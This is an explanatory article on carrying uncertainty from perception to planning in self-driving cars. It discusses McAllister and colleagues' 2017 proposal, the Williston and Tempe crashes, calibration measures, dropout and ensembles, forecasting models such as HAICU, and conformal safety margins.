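# Carrying uncertainty from perception to planning in self-driving cars

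## The 2017 proposal and the 2016 Tesla crash

A self-driving car turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking. Many systems do this with a pipeline, a chain of software components that each work on the output of the one before. Perception identifies which parts of the image are road, building or vehicle, and estimates how far away they are and where the car itself is. Prediction uses this to forecast how other road users will move. Planning then chooses a path and a speed.

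Perception is rarely certain. The perception component might give a shape at the roadside a 0.6 probability of being a cyclist and a 0.4 probability of being a signpost. A hard output contains only the best guess, "cyclist", with no measure of doubt, so the prediction component has to treat it as fact. With uncertainty propagation, the perception component passes on both probabilities, and the prediction component uses them in its own calculation.

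In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued that safe driving software needs to propagate uncertainty through the whole pipeline. The paper's three themes were safety, interpretability (explaining to passengers what the car is doing and why) and compliance (with passengers' wishes and the law). It is a position paper that proposes an architecture and a research agenda, and it contains no driving experiments.

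### How sound components fail together

Engineers often develop the components of a pipeline separately because each is easier to test and validate alone. McAllister and colleagues argue that reducing each component's errors is necessary but not enough, because components that each stay within an acceptable tolerance can still produce a disaster when their errors accumulate. They therefore want every component to receive the uncertainty of its input and pass on the uncertainty of its output. This should produce a meaningful measure of uncertainty for the whole system, on which the car can base a decision.

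Roboticists had used probabilities for decades to track objects and to merge readings from different sensors. Components that accept probabilities as input were much rarer, and most research did not follow uncertainty beyond perception. Deep neural networks had meanwhile displaced many of the older probabilistic methods because they were far better at recognising things. The paper therefore proposed Bayesian deep learning, which uses neural networks that give a distribution over answers, usually by treating the networks' weights as uncertain.

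In the paper's example, an oncoming car at an intersection is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. Perception detects the car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. The paper gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented, and for simplicity only the indicator is in doubt. Perception gives a 0.3 chance that the indicator is on. An oncoming car turns with probability 0.9 if it is indicating and 0.01 if it is not.

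With hard outputs, perception passes on the likelier answer, "off", and prediction gives a 0.01 chance of a turn. With propagation, prediction weighs both cases:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277

Suppose that slowing down has a penalty of 1 and a collision has a penalty of 50, and that a turn leads to a collision unless the car slows. If the probability of a turn is 0.01, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is less than 1, so the car drives on. If the probability is 0.277, the expected penalty is 13.85, so the car slows.

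No component in the hard-output car malfunctioned. "Off" was the better guess, 0.01 was the right forecast for a car that is not indicating, and driving on was the better choice given that forecast. The error arose between components, when the 0.3 probability that the indicator was on became 0.

The same arithmetic also shows how heavily the method depends on accurate probabilities from perception. This planner slows whenever the chance of a turn exceeds 1 in 50, and the forecast exceeds that threshold once the chance of a flashing indicator passes about 0.011. Suppose the network is overconfident and gives a flashing indicator a probability of 0.01 when 0.3 would be right. The forecast is then 0.0189, the expected cost of driving on is 0.945, and the car drives on just as it did with hard outputs. If the network errs the other way and never gives less than 0.02, the car slows for every oncoming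 vehicle. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge this second danger in general terms, noting that a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move.

Propagating uncertainty is therefore useful only to the extent that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often things happen. If a calibrated network gives each of many indicators a 0.3 chance of being on, about three in ten will be on. The paper recommends that developers plot this agreement and score systems on how much probability they assign to outcomes that are already known. It recommends concentrating these checks on perception and prediction, because the final command to the brakes or steering has to be a definite action anyway.

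### Two kinds of uncertainty

A figure such as 0.3 can arise for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. The paper's examples are an over-exposed image and a featureless wall, where the information is missing from the picture. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. It should be high when a scene is unlike anything in the training data, which is when a driving system most needs a warning.

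Pictures from a prototype show how this might look. In one, a network labels every pixel of a street scene and produces a matching map of its uncertainty, which is highest at the boundaries between classes and on distant or unfamiliar objects. In another, a network that estimates depth from a pair of cameras misjudges the depth of a red car's reflective, transparent window, and its uncertainty is high there too. These are selected examples, so they show that a network's errors and its uncertainty can coincide, but not how often they do.

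### What the paper left open

Many of the methods needed to pass uncertainty from perception to planning did not exist in 2017. One way to pass on a distribution is to sample from it, by running the perception network repeatedly with random variations and giving each result to the prediction component. Every sample takes computing time, which limits the approach in a car that has to react immediately. McAllister and colleagues left open the problem of finding a representation that captures epistemic uncertainty efficiently enough.

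They also knew of no work on scene prediction that took uncertain inputs. They suggested that prediction could produce a map of the road in which each cell holds the probability that something occupies it. Each tracked object would contribute to the map in proportion to the probability that it exists, and the software would spread that contribution over the places where the object might be. A possible pedestrian whose position is uncertain would appear as low probabilities spread over many cells. They warned that doing this in real time could be extremely difficult.

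The probabilities themselves may also be inaccurate. Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for large networks, and the usual approximations can understate uncertainty because they treat dependent quantities as independent. The model itself may start with high prior probability on incorrect explanations. If every component adds its own approximations, they all affect the planner's final figure. The paper does not explain how such errors build up, even though its argument began with accumulating errors.

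Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be unhelpful if they ignore what the self-driving car plans to do. Other drivers react to the car, but a simple chain forecasts their movements without accounting for those reactions. The paper notes that, three to ten seconds ahead, such a forecast could assign some probability to another vehicle being on any part of the road. It suggests predicting and planning together.

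The remaining problem was how to measure performance. Researchers usually scored perception by the share of pixels it labelled correctly, which gives the outline of a cloud the same weight as the vehicle ahead. McAllister and colleagues preferred to count missed objects and false detections, and to penalise large errors in distance more than small ones. They wanted to know whether a gain on a component's own metric makes the car drive better, which is also why they favoured training the components jointly. Another unresolved problem was how to divide credit between two components that do well only in combination.

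### The crash at Williston

McAllister and colleagues use a fatal crash to motivate their proposal. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of a trailer as the truck pulling it turned left across the highway. The car passed under the trailer, the impact sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling speed and steering. According to McAllister and colleagues, a perception component misidentified the white side of the trailer as bright sky, and the error carried through to motion planning. They cite the investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

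The document they cite, NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), never mentions the sky, glare or the colour of the trailer. But the paper's wording matches a June 2016 statement by Tesla, quoted by Traffic Technology Today, that the driver and Autopilot had both missed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky".

NHTSA identified no defect and attributed the failure to the design of the system. Automatic braking required the radar and the camera to agree. The camera's software identified vehicles using a large set of images of vehicles from behind, and the side of a trailer was not a "true" target for it. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Braking for crossing traffic was outside the system's expected capabilities. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its braking systems up to the 2016 model year were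 designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

The two accounts imply different kinds of uncertainty. A white trailer against a bright sky is an ambiguous input, so the uncertainty would be aleatoric. If the training images lacked side views of trailers, the uncertainty would be epistemic, and more data could reduce it.

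The car had another way to trigger braking, so the fact that the system was not designed for crossing traffic does not fully explain why it failed to brake. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* carried a second statement from Tesla, which said that since January 2016 Autopilot had also braked for anything that interrupted the ground ahead, provided the radar signal was consistent. Tesla said the trailer's high white side and a radar signature much like that of an overhead sign prevented braking in this crash.

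Tesla's engineers were less definite in private. A person familiar with a briefing to US Senate staff that July told Reuters that Tesla had two theories, in a report Fortune published as *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016). One was that the camera and radar both failed to detect the trailer. The other was that the radar may have detected it, but the braking system discounted the signal, as it was designed to do with bridges to avoid unnecessary braking.

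If the radar did detect the trailer, the Williston crash closely resembles the failure the paper describes, because a yes-or-no rule discarded evidence of an obstacle. McAllister and colleagues recommend using Bayes' rule to combine sensor data, so that a radar return can raise the probability of an obstacle even when the camera has found nothing. The size of the increase would depend on how often bridges and signs produce the same return, since braking hard for a bridge is also dangerous.

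The most detailed public record of the crash is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The NTSB examined data on 53 variables from the car and found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The camera images on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem, which is evidence against dazzle. The sunlit white panel may still have contrasted poorly with the pale sky, so Tesla's explanation remains possible but unsupported. The public copy of Tesla's written answers to NHTSA has nothing under the question about object recognition and the merging of sensor signals.

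The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Its verdict did not centre on a perception error, but it added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. Herrera (2018), in *Special Crash Investigations Program*, reports a reconstruction for NHTSA in which the whole truck came into view at 961 feet, and estimates that the driver had about seven seconds to react.

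The Williston crash is a weaker argument for propagating uncertainty than the imaginary intersection, where perception detects the oncoming car but its reading of the indicator is uncertain. The Williston log contains no truck at all. A typical perception component produces a list of objects and can attach a probability or a margin of error to each one, but it can't do this for an object it never detected. Prediction and planning would therefore receive nothing about the trailer, even if they could handle distributions perfectly.

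A defender of the proposal can reply that uncertainty can be estimated without detecting an object. The prototype described above estimates it for every pixel, whatever its label. A large patch labelled "sky" with high uncertainty, at the height of a windscreen, would be a reason to slow down even if the software had found no vehicle there. The Tesla already had a crude check of this kind, since it could cancel cruise control and display the message "Reduced Front Camera Visibility". Cruise control stayed on that afternoon, which suggests that the system classed the image as a whole as usable.

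The record is not enough to determine whether a finer map would have helped. A network can also be confident and wrong, so it might have labelled the trailer as sky with hardly any uncertainty. Testing this would require running such a network on the camera's images of the trailer from the last seconds before the impact, but the investigators recovered none.

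## Estimating uncertainty in perception and passing it to prediction

An ordinary detector gives the position of a car ahead as a single set of coordinates. To propagate uncertainty, the detector must also output an estimate of how far off those coordinates might be, and engineers have to check that these estimates are realistic. The prediction component then needs a way to use them.

### How a network estimates uncertainty

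For aleatoric uncertainty, engineers usually give the network a second output. Alongside its estimate of a quantity such as distance, the network outputs a variance, which is the squared error it expects. Nobody can label a training image with the correct variance, so the network has to learn it through the training loss, the score that training tries to minimise. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use this loss for each coordinate of an object's centre:

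loss = ½ × [(estimate − truth)² / variance + ln(variance)]

A larger variance reduces the first term and increases the second, and the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. If an estimate is off by 2 m, a variance of 4 gives a loss of 1.19, an overconfident variance of 0.25 gives 7.31, and an overcautious variance of 100 gives 2.32. Over many images, the network learns to output large variances for the kinds of input it tends to get wrong.

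It learns this only for inputs like those in its training data, so estimating epistemic uncertainty requires another method. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on when the network is in use and runs each image through it several times, with a slightly different network each time. The variance between the runs is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty (*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction*, 2025). Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that Monte Carlo dropout approximates averaging over uncertain weights.

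If each of T runs gives an estimate m and a variance v, and m̄ is the average estimate, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

total variance ≈ (1/T) × Σ v + (1/T) × Σ (m − m̄)²

The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose four runs estimate a car's distance as 19, 21, 20 and 24 m, with variances of 1, 1.5, 1 and 2.5 m². The average distance is 21 m, the average variance is 1.5 m² and the variance between the runs is 3.5 m². The total variance is 5 m², most of it epistemic, and the standard deviation is about 2.2 m.

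Dropout requires running the network T times per image instead of once. In experiments on medical images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 30 runs. If a network takes 10 milliseconds per image, 20 runs in succession take a fifth of a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 m. Running them in parallel saves time but needs more computing hardware. The same paper found that dropout tends to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain without pinpointing the errors, which would make it harder for a planner to determine when to brake.

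### Checking the probabilities

Researchers use two main scores to check these figures. The first, negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. If an object is a cyclist, a detector that gave "cyclist" a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one that gave it only 0.01 scores 4.6. For a position, the calculation uses probability density, which can exceed 1, so good scores are often negative.

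Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. Researchers sort detections into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were correct, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of detections in each bin:

calibration error = Σ (share of detections in bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose 80 of 100 detections have an average confidence of 0.9, but only 60 of them (75%) are correct, a gap of 0.15. The other 20 have an average confidence of 0.4 and 8 are correct, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the detections gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. For positions, researchers similarly check whether a region that should contain the true position 90% of the time does so.

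A low calibration error doesn't make a detector useful. A detector that gives every detection a confidence of 0.7 has perfect calibration if 70% of its detections are correct, even though those scores don't separate correct detections from incorrect ones. Beemelmanns and colleagues also calculate calibration error only from objects the detector reported, so a complete miss, like the trailer at Williston, doesn't affect it.

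### Dropout and ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The variance between their outputs replaces the variance between dropout runs as the uncertainty estimate. Ten networks need ten rounds of training as well as ten runs per image.

McAllister and colleagues doubted that uncertainties from ensembles could always be combined meaningfully across a pipeline, and they questioned whether ensembles captured the right kind of uncertainty for safety. Combining uncertainties is less of a concern if perception passes on a mean and a variance, because prediction receives the same kind of numbers whichever method produced them. Experiments are needed to check whether those numbers are accurate.

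Ensembles did better in the early experiments. According to *VOLTA* (2026), the work that introduced deep ensembles found them much better than dropout on inputs unlike the training data. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* cites a 2019 comparison of methods on altered inputs, by Ovadia and colleagues, for the finding that ensembles are consistently better calibrated than single networks. One proposed explanation is that separately trained networks differ more than dropout runs of one network, so they are less likely to share a mistake.

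*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports a less favourable result for ensembles, which it compared with dropout on networks that approximate crash simulations of a bumper beam. About 95% of true values should fall within two standard deviations of the estimate, but only 42.2% did for an ensemble of ten networks, while all of them did for dropout. The ensemble was badly overconfident, although its estimates were more accurate, with an average error of 2.89% against 4.50% for dropout. This is a single engineering benchmark unrelated to perception, but it shows that ensembles are not always well calibrated.

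In a car, the computation needed for repeated runs also matters. Beemelmanns and colleagues note that sampling-based methods are often inefficient, and their own detector outputs its variances without repeated runs.

Such outputs can still be badly calibrated, so engineers often correct them after training. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen on a separate set of data, before turning them into probabilities. It works while conditions resemble that data, but it makes the same correction in a snowstorm as on a clear day. Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore vary the correction for each object. They model the internal features of objects that the detector identified correctly in training, measure how typical a new object's features are, and adjust both its class probabilities and its position variances accordingly. They tested this on nuScenes, a set of 1,000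 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. It gave better calibration than standard corrections on both familiar and altered inputs, with a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.)

### The crash at Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Unlike the Tesla at Williston, the car had detected the obstacle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

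| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
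| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. At 4.2 seconds, for example, it treated the woman as a new vehicle with no history and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had some history again, but it assumed that a vehicle in a lane would follow the lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software always treated them as stationary.

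The car detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had designed the system to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph just before impact.

Class probabilities could have helped with the lost history. A label changes as soon as one probability overtakes another, even if both have barely moved. If a forecaster uses the probabilities instead of the label, a label change can't cause it to discard an object's history. The NTSB report doesn't give the probabilities behind the labels, so we can't tell how close the classes were.

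Passing on class probabilities might not have been enough, because the forecasts for each class were also wrong. Suppose perception had passed on invented probabilities of 0.4 for vehicle, 0.3 for bicycle and 0.3 for other. Prediction would have given a 0.7 chance that the object would move along the lane, a 0.3 chance that it would stay still and no chance that it would cross. Adding some probability of "pedestrian" might not have changed this, since the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could forecast such a crossing from a person's observed velocity, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

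Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to treat crossing the road outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because classification had also improved, the simulation doesn't show how much either change would have achieved alone. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone, and criticised Uber's safety culture.

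### Passing on existence and position

Perception can be uncertain about whether an object exists at all. The map of occupied road that McAllister and colleagues suggested could represent this together with uncertainty about position. Their description amounts to the following formula for one object's contribution to one cell:

contribution = P(object exists) × Σ P(object is at x)

The sum covers every position x at which the object would overlap the cell. Suppose a possible pedestrian has a 0.4 probability of existing, is small enough to fill one cell, and has a 0.5 probability of being in the middle cell and 0.25 of being in the cell on either side. The pedestrian then contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the middle cell and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to each side cell. McAllister and colleagues don't say how to combine several objects. If the objects are independent, a second one that contributes 0.1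 to the middle cell raises the probability that the cell is occupied from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that most forecasters still receive a yes-or-no list of detections, without each object's probability of existence. With a threshold of 0.5, the possible pedestrian above would be dropped before reaching prediction. Occupancy maps suit objects of unusual shape or unknown class, but they need a lot of computation. They also don't distinguish individual objects, so it is harder to model how road users react to one another.

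### Passing on uncertain positions and velocities

Work on position and velocity has gone further, partly because tracking software often calculates the uncertainty already. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a forecast from the previous ones and keeps a covariance, which describes the size and shape of the uncertainty around the result. Earlier forecasting models usually didn't use this covariance, but *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) fed it into Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts the paths of several road users together.

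They report that adding the covariance as an input is not enough, because Trajectron++ learns by maximising the log-likelihood of the true path. For any single example, that score is highest when the forecast is infinitely narrow and exactly right. Narrow forecasts that miss score very badly, so this kind of training doesn't have to produce overconfidence, but in their tests it did. They therefore subtracted a second term during training:

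score = log-likelihood of the true position − distance between the forecast and the tracked position

Both items in the second term are probability distributions. The tracked position is a bell curve centred on the true position, with the tracker's covariance as its width. The researchers measure the gap with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. In one dimension, for bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, it is:

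distance = (m₁ − m₂)² / [4(v₁ + v₂)] + ½ ln[(v₁ + v₂) / (2√(v₁v₂))]

If the tracker's variance is 1, a perfectly centred forecast with a variance of 0.01 has a distance of 0.81. This distance reduces the reward for being too narrow but doesn't remove it, because narrowing the forecast from a variance of 1 to 0.01 raises its log-likelihood by 2.30.

The first nuScenes test used human-annotated vehicle positions. Three seconds ahead, the new method's average error was 2.12 m, against 2.34 m for Trajectron++, although its negative log-likelihood was slightly worse, at −0.65 against −0.88. The second test used a real lidar detector and tracker, and the errors rose to 3.09 m and 3.66 m. For that test, the paper's calibration figures imply these shares of true positions inside each forecast region:

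| Region | Should contain | Trajectron++ | With uncertainty propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | 4% | 36% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 15% | 55% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99% | 21% | 67% |

Propagation made a large difference, but the forecasts were still overconfident. A planner that kept clear of the largest region would be wrong about one time in three, rather than the one time in a hundred that the forecasts implied.

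### Passing on uncertain classes

Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, adapted Trajectron++ to handle uncertainty about a road user's class, as seen at Tempe. Trajectron++ has separate components for different classes and uses the most likely label to choose between them. The new version, HAICU, has one set of components for all classes. At each moment it receives a road user's class probabilities alongside their position, velocity and acceleration, so a change in the most likely class alters some of the inputs but leaves the history intact.

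The researchers found that class changes were fairly common. In a large dataset from Lyft, the class assigned to 2.1% of road users changed during observation. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of these cases. Lyft's class probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, even for objects whose assigned class changed, so they gave a forecaster little information. The researchers therefore released PUP, a set of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo with the unfiltered probabilities from a test fleet's perception software.

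On PUP, HAICU's average error over three seconds was 0.65 m, compared with 0.75 m for Trajectron++. With only the most likely class as input, HAICU's error was 0.69 m, so more than half of the improvement came from sharing components between classes and only 0.04 m from using the class probabilities. Negative log-likelihood followed the same pattern: 0.04 for Trajectron++, −0.23 for HAICU with only the most likely class, and −0.35 with the probabilities. On the Lyft data, the two versions of HAICU performed about equally, as expected when the class probabilities there contain so little uncertainty.

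Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, measured both forecasters on PUP again. For each road user, they took five forecasts and counted only the error of the best one. Over three seconds, HAICU had a lower average error (0.63 m against 0.72 m) and a lower negative log-likelihood (−1.48 against −1.14), but a worse calibration error (0.20 against 0.16). Over eight seconds, it did better on all three measures, with a calibration error of 0.14 against 0.16.

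Shah and colleagues describe HAICU as the better calibrated forecaster, but at three seconds their evidence is negative log-likelihood, which also rewards accuracy. Calibration error has a weakness too. The best score at three seconds, 0.14, came from a simple baseline that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity, and its negative log-likelihood was very poor, at 199. The researchers also treat class uncertainty as the only difference between HAICU and Trajectron++, although the hard-label test in 2021 had shown that the shared components matter more.

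They concluded that both forecasters were underconfident, whereas Trajectron++ had been heavily overconfident in the 2021 nuScenes tests. The same forecaster can evidently err in opposite directions on different data, so making every forecast wider won't fix it for all data.

### Uncertain tracks and maps

Prediction also depends on which detections belong to the same road user. If the tracker confuses two pedestrians, it gives each of them part of the other's history. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to pass this uncertainty to prediction. One passes the probability that each pair of detections comes from the same object, and the other passes several possible tracks for each object.

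The road layout can be uncertain too. Many systems rely on maps prepared in advance, but some build a map from their sensors while driving, which helps where the road has changed or nobody has mapped it. Parked vehicles can hide a lane boundary, and distance or poor light can blur it. Most map-building software outputs boundaries without estimating how uncertain they are. Wang and colleagues report that one 2024 project added uncertainty estimates to several map-building methods without making the maps less accurate. Giving these estimates to prediction models improved their accuracy by up to 15% and made training converge 50% faster.

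## Planning when predictions are uncertain

A chance constraint keeps the estimated probability of collision below a set limit, such as 5%. A planner that instead avoided every place another road user could be might never move.

### From covariance to safety margin

Shah and colleagues built a planner that accounts for uncertainty in the predicted positions of other cars. For each future moment, the forecast gives another car's average position and a covariance. The planner uses these to calculate the ellipse that should contain the other car's centre with a chosen probability p. It then extends the ellipse by the dimensions of both cars and keeps the self-driving car's centre outside it.

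If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with standard deviation σ, the ellipse is a circle:

radius = σ × √(−2 ln(1 − p))

At 95% coverage, the radius is 2.45σ rather than the one-dimensional 1.96σ, because a position can be wrong in two dimensions. A standard deviation of 0.5 m therefore adds 1.2 m around the other car, and one of 1.0 m adds 2.4 m.

Suppose two 1.8 m wide cars are side by side, each centred in a 3.5 m lane. The gap between them is 1.7 m, which is enough for the 1.2 m margin. A 2.4 m margin would force the self-driving car almost to the outer edge of its lane. With a standard deviation of 1.1 m, the margin is 2.7 m, and the car can't pass without leaving its lane. Understating the uncertainty makes the margin too small. If the forecaster gives a standard deviation of 0.5 m when 1.0 m would be right, the "95%" circle contains the other car's centre only 53% of the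 time.

The 5% limit is higher than the actual chance of a crash at any one moment, because the other car may leave the circle on the far side, which is harmless. If the self-driving car passes at the edge of the permitted space, a collision requires an error of more than 2.45σ toward the self-driving car, which has a probability of about 0.7%. But the limit applies to each moment separately. The forecasts have ten time steps, so a 5% limit at each step guarantees only that the chance of a crash over the whole plan is at most 50%. The true figure should be far lower, partly because the planner keeps recalculating.

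Forecasters often predict several possible manoeuvres, such as turning or going straight, each with its own probability and covariance. Shah and colleagues apply the constraint to every manoeuvre, however unlikely. Their planner computes a separate plan for each one, but all the plans start with the same action because the car has to act before the other driver's choice is clear.

### Testing the effect on driving

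McAllister and colleagues asked whether better components make the car drive better. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, using traffic scenes from the CommonRoad planning benchmark. With a single forecast path for each road user, their planner had a collision in 20.6% of scenes. The rate fell to 15.4% when they added a covariance, to 12.5% when they added several possible manoeuvres, and to 7.8% when they also added an ensemble of five forecasters to capture epistemic uncertainty. The car's average speed rose slightly, so slower driving does not explain the drop in collisions.

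Better forecasts may explain part of the improvement, since averaging the ensemble's forecasts also reduced their position error by 17%. The collision rate also depended on how the planner combined the forecasts. In a version without separate manoeuvres, it was 14.6% when the planner merged the five forecasts into one bell curve and 10.7% when it kept them separate and planned for the riskiest. If half the forecasts have a car turning left and half have it turning right, a single bell curve is centred on a path that none of them predicts.

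Shah and colleagues kept the planner the same and changed only the forecaster. They ran closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a benchmark in which simulated vehicles react to what the self-driving car does. The forecasters were HAICU, which uses class probabilities, Trajectron++, which doesn't, and the constant-velocity baseline, with a fixed standard deviation of 0.14 m. The overall scores, with their standard errors, were:

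| Forecaster | 3-second horizon | 8-second horizon |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

If the runs are treated as independent, HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at eight seconds is more than three times its standard error, but its lead over constant velocity is only 1.2 times its standard error. None of the differences at three seconds is clear.

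The researchers attribute HAICU's result to uncertainty propagation and better calibration. But nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU had none to propagate during these drives. The drives tested a forecaster that had learned from class probabilities in the PUP dataset, and its shared components may also have helped. HAICU's calibration error on nuPlan was no better either. Over three seconds it was 0.19, against 0.17 for the other forecaster, and over eight seconds it was 0.13 for both.

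HAICU had a better negative log-likelihood over eight seconds, at 1.95 against 3.29. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for planners like theirs, the quality of the whole distribution matters more than the accuracy of the predicted positions. The constant-velocity forecaster is a counterexample, because the car drove better with it than with Trajectron++ despite its negative log-likelihood of 1,720.

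Another possible explanation is the width of the forecasts. The paper reports their average entropy, a measure of spread. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, the entropies at eight seconds correspond to standard deviations of about 2.4 m for Trajectron++ and 0.95 m for HAICU. At 95% coverage, the margins would be 5.9 m and 2.3 m. Margins of nearly 6 m would block many roads, and the car made only 43% of the expert driver's progress with Trajectron++, compared with 68% with HAICU.

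In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied each forecaster's covariances by factors from a quarter to five. Reducing HAICU's covariances to a third, which shrinks the margins by 42%, raised its score from 0.73 ± 0.03 to 0.77 ± 0.04, a gain within the margin of error. Progress rose from 0.60 to 0.68, but the time to collision, which assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity, fell from 3.19 to 2.35 seconds.

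Reducing the covariances of Trajectron++ to a quarter halves its margins, but its score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58. Overly wide forecasts therefore explain little of its deficit. The forecasts may also be in the wrong places. In one example, Trajectron++ does not predict that a car behind may turn right, while HAICU gives that turn an increasing probability.

Shah and colleagues describe Trajectron++'s response to scaling as erratic and HAICU's as predictable. Time to collision did vary erratically under Trajectron++, but the overall scores followed a similar pattern. As the scaling factor rose from a quarter to five, HAICU's score fell from 0.76 to 0.64 and Trajectron++'s from 0.58 to 0.47. Within this range, overly wide margins did more harm than overly narrow ones.

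### Setting the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction replaces this trial and error with a scaling factor calculated from past mistakes. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, applied it to traffic that a drone had filmed on German motorways. They set aside 685 scenes that the forecaster had not trained on. For each scene, they divided the forecast's error by the standard deviation it had predicted in that direction, so a score of 2 means an error of two standard deviations. They then sorted the scores and, for 95% coverage, took the one at this rank:

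rank = 0.95 × (685 + 1), rounded up = 652

That score becomes the factor that multiplies the standard deviation of new forecasts. If it is 3, a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 m gets a circle of radius 1.5 m, instead of the 1.2 m that the bell curve implies. Chugh and Dorn calculated a separate factor for each future moment, because errors grow with time.

On new scenes, the regions contained the true position 95.7% of the time for a forecaster using dropout and 95.4% for an ensemble. The ensemble's regions were 19% narrower, which would leave a planner more room with nearly the same coverage.

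The guarantee requires the new scene and the 685 earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have occurred in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 686 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 652nd of the earlier scores is 652/686, or just over 95%. The guarantee doesn't depend on errors following a bell curve or on a good forecaster, although a poor forecaster gets large regions.

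The guarantee is also an average over all scenes. Overall coverage could be 95% even if it were 99% on quiet stretches of road and 80% when another driver cuts in. Each moment has its own region, so 95% coverage at every moment does not mean that 95% of complete paths stay inside their regions.

Changed conditions break exchangeability. Errors from dry motorways are a poor guide to errors in snow or at a city junction, so a factor based on them could be much too small. Recalculating it requires new data, which the car doesn't have when conditions first change.

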